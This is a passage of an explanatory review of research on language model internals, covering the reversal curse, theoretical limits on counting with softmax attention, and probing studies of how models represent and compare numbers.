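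Even after reverse training on a set of 100,000 invented biographies, models could almost never recover a person's full name from the birth date alone, though they could recover it from all six biographical details with up to 99.8% accuracy. Golovneva and colleagues think the models associate the name with all the details jointly. The valid-inverse objection may also apply here, since a birth date is unlikely to identify one person among 100,000.

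### Recall that starts from a name

Models can appear to have learned the reverse of a fact when they only have to choose it from a list. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models on the invented celebrities, then tested them with open questions and four-option multiple-choice questions. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B. The scores for open questions measure how much of the expected wording appeared in the answer.

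| Question | Facts learned name first | Facts learned description first |
|---|---|---|
| Open: give the description | 94.4% | 4.9% |
| Open: give the name | 2.7% | 86.1% |
| Multiple choice: pick the description | 71.8% | 28.1% |
| Multiple choice: pick the name | 78.3% | 31.4% |

The model showed the reversal curse on open-ended questions. On multiple-choice questions, it did well in both directions if it had learned the facts with the name first. If it had learned them with the description first, it scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, even on questions it could answer without the options.

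Lin and colleagues propose that this happens because models begin their recall from names. If a question describes a director and offers four names, a model that learned the facts name first can recall each candidate's description and pick the one that matches. A model that learned them description first can recall little from the names, and apparently it does not start from the description in the question, though it could.

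The researchers tested this by asking four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. The models usually wrote a sentence that began with a name, even for facts they had learned description first (between 71% and 99% of the time). One model had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies". When it was asked to match the composer's description to a name, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer and chose him.

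Training for 20 passes through the data instead of 3 did not help with the facts that were learned with the description first. Training on multiple-choice questions about other invented people improved answers about those people but not about the original ones.

Lin and colleagues take success on the multiple-choice questions as evidence that models understand that A and B are equivalent. But checking each option requires only forward recall, so these results do not show that the models can retrieve a fact in reverse.

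The same process might help a model that reasons before answering. The model could list celebrities who might be Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, recall each one's mother, and stop when it finds her name. This would work for Tom Cruise, whom the model is likely to list, but not for someone too obscure for it to list. A search tool would help in more cases, because it puts the fact in the prompt.

### Names made of several tokens

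The training order explains why a model gets no direct practice in the reverse direction, but not why a model that has seen thousands of other facts in both orders fails to learn a general rule. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest that the model fails to connect its different internal representations of the same person. In cognitive science, the *binding problem* is the general difficulty of joining separate pieces of information into one concept.

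Wang and Sun first trained ordinary transformers on facts in which each person was a single item with its own embedding instead of a name. The training data included both directions of the facts for one group of people and only one direction for another. The models then had to supply the missing direction.

They succeeded, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. Reciprocal rank is 1 when the right answer ranks first, ½ when it ranks second, and so on. The researchers reported the best result from each training run, which somewhat inflates the scores. When the researchers gave every person a two-token name, with each token shared by ten people, accuracy fell to 0.0%.

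Wang and Sun propose two causes. The first is inconsistency. A model uses its lower layers to represent a person it reads about and its upper layers to represent a person it is about to name, and nothing forces the two representations to match. What the model learns when Mary Stone is the answer may therefore be unavailable when she appears in a question.

The other proposed cause is *entanglement*, in which learning about one person disturbs what the model has learned about another. Suppose a and b are the vectors for two people, and α and β are the neuron activations that produce them. Ignoring some details of the network, a training step of size η changes a by

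Δa = −η(‖α‖² gₐ + (α·β) g_b)

where gₐ and g_b are the gradients that training on each person would apply. If α·β is zero, the model can update the two people separately. If ‖α‖² is 1 and α·β is 0.5, the gradient for the second person also changes the first person's vector, at half strength. People with similar names are likely to activate many of the same neurons.

Wang and Sun tried to reduce inconsistency by training a model to predict the right person's internal vector instead of the tokens of their name. This model could reverse many facts, but it did worse as they added layers or made more people share parts of their names. Giving each full name its own storage improved the results considerably. The same storage did not help a standard transformer, which suggests that inconsistency is the more basic obstacle. These methods depend on knowing in advance where the model represents each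 person and that no two people share a full name, so they would not transfer easily to ordinary text.

One experiment also suggests that names of several tokens make reverse recall harder. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 100 invented married couples. After training on facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob", the model had 0% accuracy when asked for Bob's wife. They then added training sentences that contain no new information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". Accuracy rose to about 50%, although no training sentence asked the model to predict Alice from Bob's name.

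The method is sensitive to wording. Replacing the sentence about Alice's husband with the simpler "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work. A common mistake was to answer that Bob's wife is Bob, as if the model had learned to copy the most recent name it saw.

Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers such as "34", about 50% for names of two tokens and 10% for names of three. These results fit Wang and Sun's account better than the explanation that extra tokens only give the model more chances to make a mistake. Under that explanation, near-perfect accuracy on one token should have led to high accuracy on three. However, numbers and ordinary names differ in more than length.

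### One fact or two

A model that answers in both directions may still have stored the two directions separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for a shared representation in the models they had trained with hidden words. They recorded the activations inside the MLP blocks when each model supplied the missing name, and found that the activations for the original fact and its reverse were far apart.

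The model might still have learned a consistent way of getting from a fact to its reverse. To check, the researchers subtracted the activations for each reversed fact from those for the original and trained a linear probe to distinguish these differences from the differences between separate facts. In Gemma, the probe could not distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. In BERT, it mostly could not distinguish them from two facts about the same person.

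Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that training with hidden words probably makes the model store a second entry for the reverse direction, rather than a single fact it can reach from either name. The distance measurements cover only 20 facts, and a linear probe would miss a nonlinear connection between the two entries.

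## Mathematical results on counting and on one-directional learning

A short calculation shows why a network that learns a fact in one order learns almost nothing about the reverse.

### One training step on "A then B"

Consider a model that reads one token and predicts the next. Every token has an input vector e and an output vector u, and a matrix W connects the two. The logit of B after A is

e_A·W·u_B

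Training on the text "A then B" changes W so that this logit rises. The steepest way to raise it is to add a multiple of e_A u_Bᵀ, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is entry i of e_A times entry j of u_B. If the size of the step is η, the logit of A after B changes by

e_B·(η e_A u_Bᵀ)·u_A = η (e_B·e_A)(u_B·u_A)

By the same rule, the logit of B after A rises by η (e_A·e_A)(u_B·u_B), which equals η if all the vectors have length 1. But the dot product of two different names' vectors is usually close to zero. For random vectors of length 1 with 4,096 entries, it is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. The reverse change contains the product of two such numbers, so it is about 4,000 times smaller than the forward change.

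(A full training step also lowers the logits of other tokens after A. That part contains the factor e_B·e_A too, so it has little effect on what the model predicts after B.)

Suppose W starts at zero, η is 1, and the vectors are

e_A = (1, 0), e_B = (0.1, 1), u_A = (1, 0.1), u_B = (0, 1)

After one step on "A then B", W has a 1 in its top right corner and zeros elsewhere. The logits are then:

| Next token | After A | After B |
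|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| B | 1 | 0.1 |

The forward logit is a hundred times the reverse logit. Making the names' vectors more similar would not help much, because the overlap raises the logit of B after B more than the logit of A after B. The model would be more likely to repeat the name in the question than to give the right answer.

### Proofs that the asymmetry lasts

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, prove that simple models do not learn to reverse facts in general, even if they take many training steps and see many other facts in both orders, as real models do. Their first model is the one above, except that each token has a single fixed random vector for both input and output. The training data contain pairs such as an author and a book. Every pair appears in both orders except one, which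 appears only as "A then B".

The theorem compares two losses, where a loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right token. One is the average over the training data, and the other is for the missing reverse. If the vectors have enough entries, then with high probability, throughout training,

reverse loss now / reverse loss at the start ≥ (training loss now / training loss at the start)^ε

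where ε can be as close to zero as one likes, at the cost of longer vectors. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the training loss falls to a thousandth of its starting value. The reverse loss must still be at least 93% of what it was. With 800 tokens and a start from random guessing, the probability of the right answer could rise from 1 in 800 to about 1 in 500 at most.

The other pairs don't help because each one changes a different part of the matrix. If every vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, training on "A then B" raises the entry in row A and column B, but the reverse question depends on the entry in row B and column A. The result also holds for a model that learned to reverse other pairs before it is trained on the new one.

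One could force the two entries to be equal, but Zhu and colleagues note that a training objective that treats both directions alike might teach a model "tall is John" from "John is tall".

Their second model is a one-layer transformer trained on three-token sentences, "A → B" and "B ← A", where the arrows stand for a relation and its inverse. As training continues, the probability of the right answer approaches 1 in the trained direction but never exceeds 1/M in the other, where M is the vocabulary size. The proof assumes that each name is one token, that the weights start at zero, and that the last token does not attend to itself.

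Under that last assumption, the arrow can attend only to the name before it when the model predicts the third token, so the prediction depends on the name alone. The model cannot store the rule that ← undoes →, so its failure to learn the rule from other pairs follows from its design. The first model has no relation token at all. Both models also leave out MLP blocks, and neither proof covers names of several tokens.

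To see whether larger networks behave the same way, Zhu and colleagues trained a 24-layer transformer with GPT-2's design (GPT-2 is an early OpenAI model). It learned 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in one order. Over ten runs, it did no better than random guessing on the 60 missing reverses. When given a single name, the model assigned the name's partner a high logit for every direction that appeared in training and a logit close to zero for the missing ones, as the theory predicts.

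But Wang and Sun's transformers learned to supply missing directions when each person was represented as a single item, so the theorem does not describe every deep network. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference explains their results.

The same mathematics applies to chains of facts. Training separately on "A → B" and "B → C" strengthens the entries that link A to B and B to C, but not the one that links A to C. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under similar assumptions, a model asked to go directly from A to C does no better than guessing. If it writes B first, it can then use the link from B to C. Chain of thought would therefore help even when the calculation is short enough for one pass through the network.

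### When the model has to predict the earlier name

The remedy in the toy model is to train it to predict A from B. Each such training step adds η e_B u_Aᵀ to W, which raises the logit of A after B by the full η. Training with hidden words includes this kind of step whenever it hides A in "A is B", which is why BERT succeeded in Coda-Forno and colleagues' experiments only when training hid the missing name.

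Masked diffusion models also learn by restoring randomly hidden tokens. To generate text, they start with every token hidden and fill them in. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, training on hidden tokens only partly explains why the curse affects these models less. Training on "[hidden] is B" teaches the model to recover A when B is on the right. The reverse question, "B is [hidden]", puts B on the left, and the training objective doesn't guarantee that the model can apply what it learned when B was on the right.

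The paper explains the transfer with a one-layer model in which token B adds

α × Y_AB

to the logit of A at the hidden position. Y_AB measures how strongly B suggests A, and α is the share of attention that the hidden position gives to B. Many current models encode positions in a way that affects only the attention, so Y_AB is the same wherever B stands. Suppose training has raised Y_AB to 4. If B gets 80% of the attention in the trained order and 50% in the reverse order, it adds 3.2 to the logit of A in one case and 2.0 in the other.

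The paper proves that each training step on "[hidden] is B" raises Y_AB and lowers the corresponding number for every other answer. Changing the numbers for B in this way also reduces the loss on the reverse question. It is less certain that enough attention reaches B in its new position. For RoPE, the most widely used position encoding, the paper proves that attention scores in the two orders are positively correlated on average, but only under a statistical assumption that nobody has established for real models. For ALiBi, another encoding, the correlation is perfect because position only adds a constant to the score.

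The researchers tested this by changing the position encoding in small models trained on letter pairs in only one order. Learned absolute positions, an older method, mix position into the information that attention copies, so they should transfer worst. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | 10 tokens, same → reverse order | 20 tokens, same → reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 99.8 → 0.0 | 99.8 → 0.0 |
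| Masked, absolute positions | 98.3 → 11.5 | 97.8 → 27.8 |
| Masked, RoPE | 99.3 → 43.1 | 97.4 → 55.7 |
| Masked, ALiBi | 99.7 → 99.8 | 99.5 → 99.5 |

The results rank as the theory predicts, and the three masked models differ only in position encoding. This is stronger evidence than the proofs alone. In LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, fine-tuning on parent-child pairs in one order also raised the probability of the right name in the reverse order, though not to the same level.

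The analysis does not cover how a model learns that "parent" is the inverse of "child", or how it avoids reversing sentences that have no valid reverse. The proofs also omit interactions between layers.

### Counting with averages

Most theorems about counting concern what a network of a given size could compute with the best possible weights. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* describes two ways a one-layer transformer could count how often a token appears in a list.

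One way for a transformer to count tokens is to build a histogram. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens with the vectors a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0) and c = (0, 0, 1). For the list "a b a c", an attention head that attends equally to all four positions outputs their average, (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). Multiplying by the length of the list gives the count of each token, (2, 1, 1), and an MLP block can pick out the requested count.

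The model needs information about the length because averaging discards it. The lists "a b" and "a b a b" have the same average, so a transformer without information about positions could not distinguish one a from two, though it could still compute that half the tokens are a's.

The histogram also needs a separate direction for every token, so the embedding dimension d, the number of entries in each vector, must be at least the vocabulary size m. With only two entries, the vectors for three tokens have to overlap. If a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8), the vectors in "a b a c" add up to (2.6, 1.8). The model would count 2.6 a's instead of 2, because c adds 0.6 to the first entry, and round the result to 3. If the list were repeated ten times, the count would be 26 instead of 20.

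If m is at least twice d, some pair of tokens must overlap by at least 1/√(2d − 1). A list of n tokens split evenly between those two then gives an error of at least n / (2√(2d − 1)).

The other method works for any vocabulary. The head attends only to tokens that match the one in the question. If there are seven matches, each receives a seventh of the attention, and the model can recover the count by inverting 1/7. This gets harder as the count grows because the fractions get closer together. The difference between 1/2 and 1/3 is about 0.17, but the difference between 1/100 and 1/101 is about 0.0001. The paper proves that an MLP block with one hidden layer needs a number of neurons proportional to the length of the longest list it has to handle. The attention scores must also grow in proportion to the logarithm of the length, so that other tokens receive little attention.

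Finding how often the most common token appears is harder still. In the proof, one person has the first half of a list and another has the second half. To learn whether any token appears in both halves, the second person needs detailed information about the first half. A single attention layer can pass on only the information that fits in its output vectors. The number of bits in those vectors must therefore grow with the length of the list or the size of the vocabulary, whichever is smaller. A larger MLP block after the attention layer cannot recover the lost information.

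The researchers also trained small two-layer networks with embedding dimensions from 8 to 128. The vocabulary size at which accuracy fell below 80% rose roughly in proportion to the dimension. Gemini 1.5 made larger errors on lists with more distinct tokens than on two-token lists of the same length. But Xu and Ma found no such effect for letters in words.

### Attention spread over many items

Both counting methods rely on attention, which uses softmax to turn scores into shares that add up to 1. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that this limits how well a head can single out a token in a long text. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, no token among n can receive a larger share than

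e^δ / n

A token's term in the softmax is at most e^δ times the smallest possible term, and the total contains n terms at least that large, so the token's share is at most e^δ/n. In a transformer with a fixed vocabulary, δ has an upper limit, so every share must shrink towards zero as the text grows.

The practical effect depends on δ. Veličković and colleagues gave the open model Gemma 2B about 4,000 tokens of code and found an average δ of 5.7 across its attention heads. At that value, if one token has the top score and all the others have the lowest, it receives 97% of the attention among ten tokens, about 23% among 1,000, and about 7% among 4,000. But the largest δ in the same model was 14.8, enough for a head to give one token over 99% of its attention even among 4,000. The theorem shows that attention eventually spreads out, but not necessarily at the lengths people use.

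Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, compare nearly identical sequences, such as a long row of 1s and the same row with one more 1. The extra 1 barely changes the average. Under assumptions about position encoding, they prove that the final vectors for the two rows become arbitrarily close as the rows grow. Computers store these vectors with limited precision, so at some length the vectors become identical and the model has to give the same answer for both rows.

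When Gemini 1.5 counted long rows of 1s, by far its most common answer was 100. Barbero and colleagues suggest that the model was estimating rather than counting. The result also fits the frequency explanation, because a preference for common numbers can decide the answer if the vector barely distinguishes 97 from 103.

A related result excludes vocabulary size as the cause. In *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) study a single attention layer that counts the spaces in a text, with all letters treated as one symbol. For a text of n spaces, the layer's output lies on a line at the position

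n / (n + γ)

where γ is the weight of an end marker relative to one space. With γ = 10, going from one space to two moves the output by 0.076, while going from 50 to 51 moves it by 0.003. A larger γ makes the steps more even, but also smaller, so the model has to magnify them more. To count correctly up to a length L after rounding, γ has to grow in proportion to L², and the weights have to grow too. If the layer simply added up its inputs instead of averaging them, weights of a fixed size would be enough.

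This limit applies when the model reads the count off the line as a single number. A language model instead has a separate output vector for each number token, and Shaffy and colleagues show that weights of a fixed size are then sufficient. In their designs, however, the correct number's lead over its neighbours shrinks as L grows, so a small disturbance elsewhere in the network could change the answer.

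An experiment on a different task isolates the effect of softmax. In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) trained a network to pick the highest-priority item from sets of up to 16, partly by counting how many rivals outrank each item. With softmax, the network was right on only 42% of sets of 4,096 items. Mohsenvand then kept the same weights but replaced the softmax with a hard reading, which takes only the best matches and counts the ties. Accuracy was then at least 99.96% at every set size, which shows that the network had learned the right comparisons and that the errors came from the softmax blurring them.

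That repair depends on the network giving the right items the highest scores. Veličković and colleagues warn that hard attention can make an ordinary trained transformer worse, because on long inputs the wrong item may score highest.

### Failures within the limits

These theorems are most relevant to long lists and cannot explain why a large model miscounts the r's in "strawberry". The alphabet has 26 letters, and current models have embedding dimensions in the thousands, so each letter can easily have a separate direction. The method that turns 1/7 into 7 needs about four neurons for each possible count, or 400 for lists of up to 100 items, and a single MLP block in a large model has thousands.

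Pretrained models also fail on lists that are well within the limits. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* tested four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on lists of 5 to 30 numbers, drawn from two, four or eight distinct numbers. The models made mistakes even though their embedding dimensions are all above 2,000. With 2,048 dimensions, the overlap theorem guarantees an error of only 0.23 for a list of 30, which disappears after rounding. The guaranteed error does not reach 0.5 until the list has 64 tokens. Actual overlaps may be larger than the guaranteed minimum, but that would be a property of the trained model rather than a limit on all models of its size.

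A later version of the paper adds a bound on how sharply a model's output must respond to small changes in its input. The bound uses a formula for the maximum distance between the two most similar embeddings. For 100,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives a maximum of about 700 for vectors of length 1, but two such vectors can be at most 2 apart. The bound therefore doesn't meaningfully restrict the model at that scale.

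The theorems describe a loss of focus that failing models do not seem to show, which limits how much the theorems explain. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) compared prompts on which five small Llama and Qwen models miscounted a repeated word with prompts on which they counted correctly, and found that attention was spread over the list almost identically. In Llama-3.2-1B, for example, the entropy of attention, a measure of how evenly it is spread, was 2.17 for the failures and 2.13 for the successes. These figures are averages over all layers, so one important head could still have changed, but they are evidence against a general loss of focus.

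A network can also be large enough to count but fail to learn how. Shaffy and colleagues emphasise that their bounds concern which weights exist, not whether training finds them. When they used Adam, a standard training method, to train the version of their model without normalization, γ lagged behind the value that accurate counting requires. Pretraining on ordinary text gives a model far less practice at exact counting than these experiments do. Researchers can often read the right count from the internal vectors of models that answer wrongly, so some failures must arise after the model has done the counting.

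## Probing studies of how models represent and compare numbers

A model that picks the smaller of two numbers when asked for the larger may have no internal record of their sizes, or it may have one and fail to use it. In letter counting, Datta and colleagues found the right count in the vectors of models that answered wrongly. Researchers have used probes to look for a similar record of size in number comparison, but they disagree about whether models store a number's separate digits or its overall size.

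### Numbers stored digit by digit

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva first had Llama 3 8B compare whole numbers below 1,000 that differ in a single digit, such as 121 and 171. A model that compared overall sizes should have struggled most when only the units differed. Llama was wrong 6% of the time when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed, even though numbers with different hundreds digits were at least 100 apart.

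Levy and Geva then looked for the digits with a *circular probe*. It maps an internal vector to a point on a plane, and training pushes the point for digit t towards an angle of 36t degrees, like an hour on a ten-hour clock, so a 7 belongs at 252 degrees. Each decimal place has its own probe, and joining the digits they predict gives the whole number.

After training on 1,800 numbers, the probes recovered every digit of 91% of the remaining 200 numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the first few layers. Probes for digits in bases other than 10 were typically no more than 20% accurate. Llama has a single token for each number up to 999, so it must have learned the digits of those numbers in training.

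To test whether Llama uses these digits, Levy and Geva changed them. In a prompt such as "375 + 0 =", they moved the tens digit five steps, to the opposite side of its circle, which should change the 7 to a 2 and the answer to 325. Llama gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, and about half of its answers came close. A similar intervention on a linear code for the number's size worked less than 1% of the time. The digit code affects the output, but the low success rate suggests that Llama also stores the number in other ways, or had already passed on some of the information before the intervention.

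A digit code could easily produce comparison errors. The model has to find the highest decimal place where two numbers differ, and misreading one digit there can reverse the answer even if the numbers are far apart. A circular code also puts 9 next to 0, so a small disturbance might turn the largest digit into the smallest.

Comparing decimals also requires aligning the digits after the decimal point from the left. A model that aligned 11 and 8 from the right, as in whole numbers, would choose 9.11 as larger than 9.8. However, Levy and Geva tested only whole numbers, and Sandoval fixed the 9.11 error by changing attention heads rather than how the model represents digits.

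### Comparing 5.7 × 10² with 580

Matching digits is less useful when two numbers are in different notations. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The models made many mistakes on these questions but none when both numbers used the same notation.

The researchers first used a method from *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024), training a linear probe to estimate each number's logarithm. On a logarithmic scale, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 1,000 and 2,000. In Mistral-7B, the best probe had a median error of 2.3% on the comparison questions and 19% on numbers in scientific papers.

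Even 2.3% is too imprecise to distinguish 570 from 580 in the example, because they differ by only 1.8%. When two numbers were within about 15% of each other, comparing their estimated sizes was no better than guessing. But a second probe, trained on the vector at the end of the question to identify the larger number, did much better. The table compares its accuracy with that of the models' own answers after one worked example. The last two columns give the models' accuracy after two kinds of fine-tuning.

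| Model | Original answers | Comparison probe | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning that also trains the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
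| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 99.0% |

GPT-4.1, which outsiders cannot probe, answered 94.2% of the questions correctly. It made errors at all size ratios, but especially when the numbers were close.

Some of the small models' errors have little to do with numbers. Llama-2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, and the correct answer in the worked example was also second. When the researchers swapped the numbers in that example, Llama-2 always chose the first number. Giving five examples improved every model, but the small ones still did no better than chance on numbers within about 7% of each other.

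The comparison between probe and model is also uneven, because the probe was trained on 8,000 labelled questions and the model was given one example. Ordinary fine-tuning on those questions raised the models' average accuracy from 57.3% to 91.6% and narrowed the gap between their answers and the probes' from 39 percentage points to 5. Much of the failure was therefore easy to train away, which fits the idea that the models had the information but did not use it to answer. But fine-tuning might also have taught them a new way to compare numbers.

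### Training the internal comparison

Yuchi and colleagues also fine-tuned the models with an extra term in the loss:

total loss = answer loss + 0.02 × comparison loss

The comparison loss is high when a probe attached about 90% of the way through the network picks the wrong number. Training to reduce this loss changes both the probe and the network, so the network's internal vectors distinguish the larger number more clearly. Average accuracy rose to 94.8%, 3.2 points above ordinary fine-tuning. Six models improved, and Llama-3.1 became slightly worse.

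This is stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy alone, which could be just as high even if the model's answers did not depend on the comparison. In the fine-tuning experiment, both versions of each model learned from the same questions and answers, but one was also trained to make its internal comparison clearer. This extra training would be less likely to improve the answers if they did not depend on that comparison.

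The result could have other explanations. The extra term also changes earlier layers, which may help in ways unrelated to the comparison. A fine-tuned model may also have learned to use information that the original ignored. Yuchi and colleagues did not alter the comparison while a model was answering, which would be a more direct test.

Across the seven models, those with more accurate probes in the first three layers also tended to answer more accurately, even though probes that early were still poor. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that information is more useful when it appears early because later layers can then use it.

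### Sums that models compute but do not check

Timing also seems to explain why some models fail to notice wrong sums. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) showed four small models solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples" and tested whether they called them valid. All four models could complete the sums correctly every time. But when Qwen2.5-1.5B was given pairs made up of an error-free solution and a version that repeated the same wrong number, it judged only 12% of the pairs correctly. It judged about 60% correctly when the wrong number appeared only once.

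The difference arises because the models mostly check whether the two written numbers match. Bertolazzi and colleagues found attention heads in the lower and middle layers that attend strongly to matching digits, which they call *consistency heads*. When they patched six of these heads in Qwen with outputs from a prompt whose numbers did not match, the model detected many of the repeated errors.

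A linear probe could read the correct sum only in higher layers, after most of the checking had taken place. The researchers therefore took the vector from layer 22 and added it to the residual stream at layer 1, one token later. Accuracy on the repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, and accuracy on the easier errors did not fall much. The model could evidently use the sum to check the solution if it was available early enough. (A vector from layer 22 contains more than the sum, so some other part of it may have helped.)

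In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested whether a model represents the correct sum internally even when it gives a wrong answer. They gave a small Gemma 2 model three-digit additions and trained probes on the vector at the equals sign, just before the answer. In the last layers, several kinds of probe identified the first digit of the correct sum more than 90% of the time. The model got half of the questions wrong, so the probes must have been right on at least 80% of those.

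Sun and colleagues tested whether the probes had learned to add the input numbers themselves. At layer 5, probes could already read the digits of both inputs with 88% to 100% accuracy, but probes there could not identify the sum well, so having the inputs was not enough. They conclude that the vectors in later layers probably contain partial, noisy information about the answer, which the probes learn to clean up.

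A probe can also predict with over 90% accuracy whether the model is about to make a mistake. Probes trained on plain additions remained about 85% accurate on the steps of word problems. When the researchers used one to flag suspicious steps and asked the model to redo them, the model corrected at most 11.8% of the 178 real errors flagged, so errors were much easier to detect than to correct.

### Digits and sizes together

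Models can store both the digits of a number and its overall size. If the size is stored with a 2% error, a model can use it to tell 570 from 900 but not from 580, while the digits can give the exact number. Levy and Geva suggest that storing digits is also more robust to noise. A 1% error turns 120 into 121 if the model stores only the size, but is too small to change any single digit.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) trained probes that treat a number's vector as a mixture of sine waves in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*. A wave that repeats every 10 numbers could identify a number's units digit, and one that repeats every 1,000 could indicate its rough size. In most of the layers and models tested, the probes identified numbers in ordinary text with over 90% accuracy, including numbers absent from their training data.

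Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, compared how well size and number of digits explain the distances between number vectors in Llama and Mistral models. Logarithmic size accounted for 55% to 63% of the variation, and number of digits for 8% to 15%. This shows that the vectors reflect size, but it does not rule out Levy and Geva's digit code, because Cacioli tested only 26 numbers, most of them round, and measured how many digits each had, not which digits they were.

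At least one model seems to compare numbers by their size. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Qwen2.5-7B finds the larger of two two-digit numbers. The numbers' vectors lie along a curve, but the model uses a straight direction through that space. An attention head copies the first number to the position of the second, where the two add up to a point on a plane. Neurons in one MLP block then compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in the next block combine the results.

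Patching confirms that these directions affect the answer. When Hindupur and colleagues copied internal vectors from a run comparing 60 and 10 into a run comparing 3 and 10, the model answered 3. The patch transferred the information that the first number was larger, but not the number 60. All the pairs had different tens digits, however, so the experiment does not show how the model tells 61 from 64.

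The errors also suggest that models use more than one method to compare numbers. Llama's mistakes on whole numbers did not depend much on how close the numbers were, but its mistakes in mixed notation did. Cacioli found that closeness also mattered when Llama compared expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". It was right 75% of the time when one quantity was 5% larger than the other, and 89% when it was three times as large. Models may compare approximate sizes when they cannot match the digits.

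With units of measurement, even approximate size may not be what decides the answer. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models to compare lengths such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. Here the larger number is in the first length and the larger unit in the second. A formula that knew only which number and which unit was larger explained 82% of the variation in Qwen3-4B's preferences, compared with 69% for the true difference in length. For lengths within a factor of about 1.6, the figures were 76% and 2%. (The second figure is low partly because true differences vary so little among close pairs.)

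Sasaki and colleagues also changed the model's internal vectors. Changing the directions for the two separate cues shifted the answers more effectively than changing the directions for lengths on a common scale. Models might compare 5.7 × 10² with 580 in the same way, with the power of ten as the unit, but the experiments did not include scientific notation.

### Why a readable number may not be a used one

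In Cacioli's results, Llama's late layers store information about number size that the model does not appear to use. The logarithmic pattern was strongest in these layers, but changing the size direction in layer 23 affected comparisons only 1.2 times as much as changing a random direction. In layer 5, where the pattern was weaker, the ratio was 4.1, though even there the average effect on the answer's probability was under 3 percentage points. The late layers might still use size in a form that a change along one straight direction would miss.

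A probe can also succeed by memorising. Cacioli's linear probe had 4,096 weights, one for each entry of the vector, and only 26 numbers to fit. It would have fitted 26 random labels just as well, so its perfect fit in every layer could not show which layer represented size best.

Researchers can detect this problem with a *control task*. They give each number a random label, say 41 for 570 and 7 for 580, and train the same kind of probe to predict the labels when the numbers reappear in new sentences. A probe that does well must have memorised the labels. Only the difference between probe accuracy on the real task and on the control task is then good evidence about the model. Levy and Geva's tests with other bases have a similar purpose. If the circular probes could find whatever pattern they were trained to find, they should have worked about as well in base 9 as in base 10.

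Even without memorising, a probe may detect something that only correlates with a number's size, such as how many digits it has. The numbers in Yuchi and colleagues' questions have two to nine digits, with the same number of questions for each length. If the numbers of each length are evenly spread, a probe that detected only length would explain about 99% of the variation in their logarithms. The Mistral probe's 99.8% is therefore less impressive than it looks. Its median error of 2.3% is better evidence, because guesses based on length alone would typically be off by more than half.

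The same probe's success depended on the notation in its training examples. When trained only on ordinary notation, it explained just 56% of the variation in scientific notation, and when trained only on scientific notation, it explained just 34% of the variation in ordinary notation. A probe trained on both may have learned to combine two separate representations, so its success does not prove that the model puts both notations on one scale.

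Regular patterns in the vectors can also mislead. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compared a transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network. The LSTM's number embeddings had a stronger wave repeating every 10 numbers, but by a standard measure they separated the units digits about a hundred times less clearly. A strong wave therefore doesn't guarantee that a linear probe or a later layer can read the digit.

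A failed probe is weak evidence that information is missing. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, a linear regression could not recover the first digit of the sum, but a circular probe and a classifier could. Štefánik and colleagues tried to recover a token of a long number from the vector of the token after it. The tuned lens succeeded about half the time, and their wave-based probe succeeded 99% of the time. Probes they trained on artificial arithmetic prompts also failed on ordinary text, but those trained on ordinary text worked on both.

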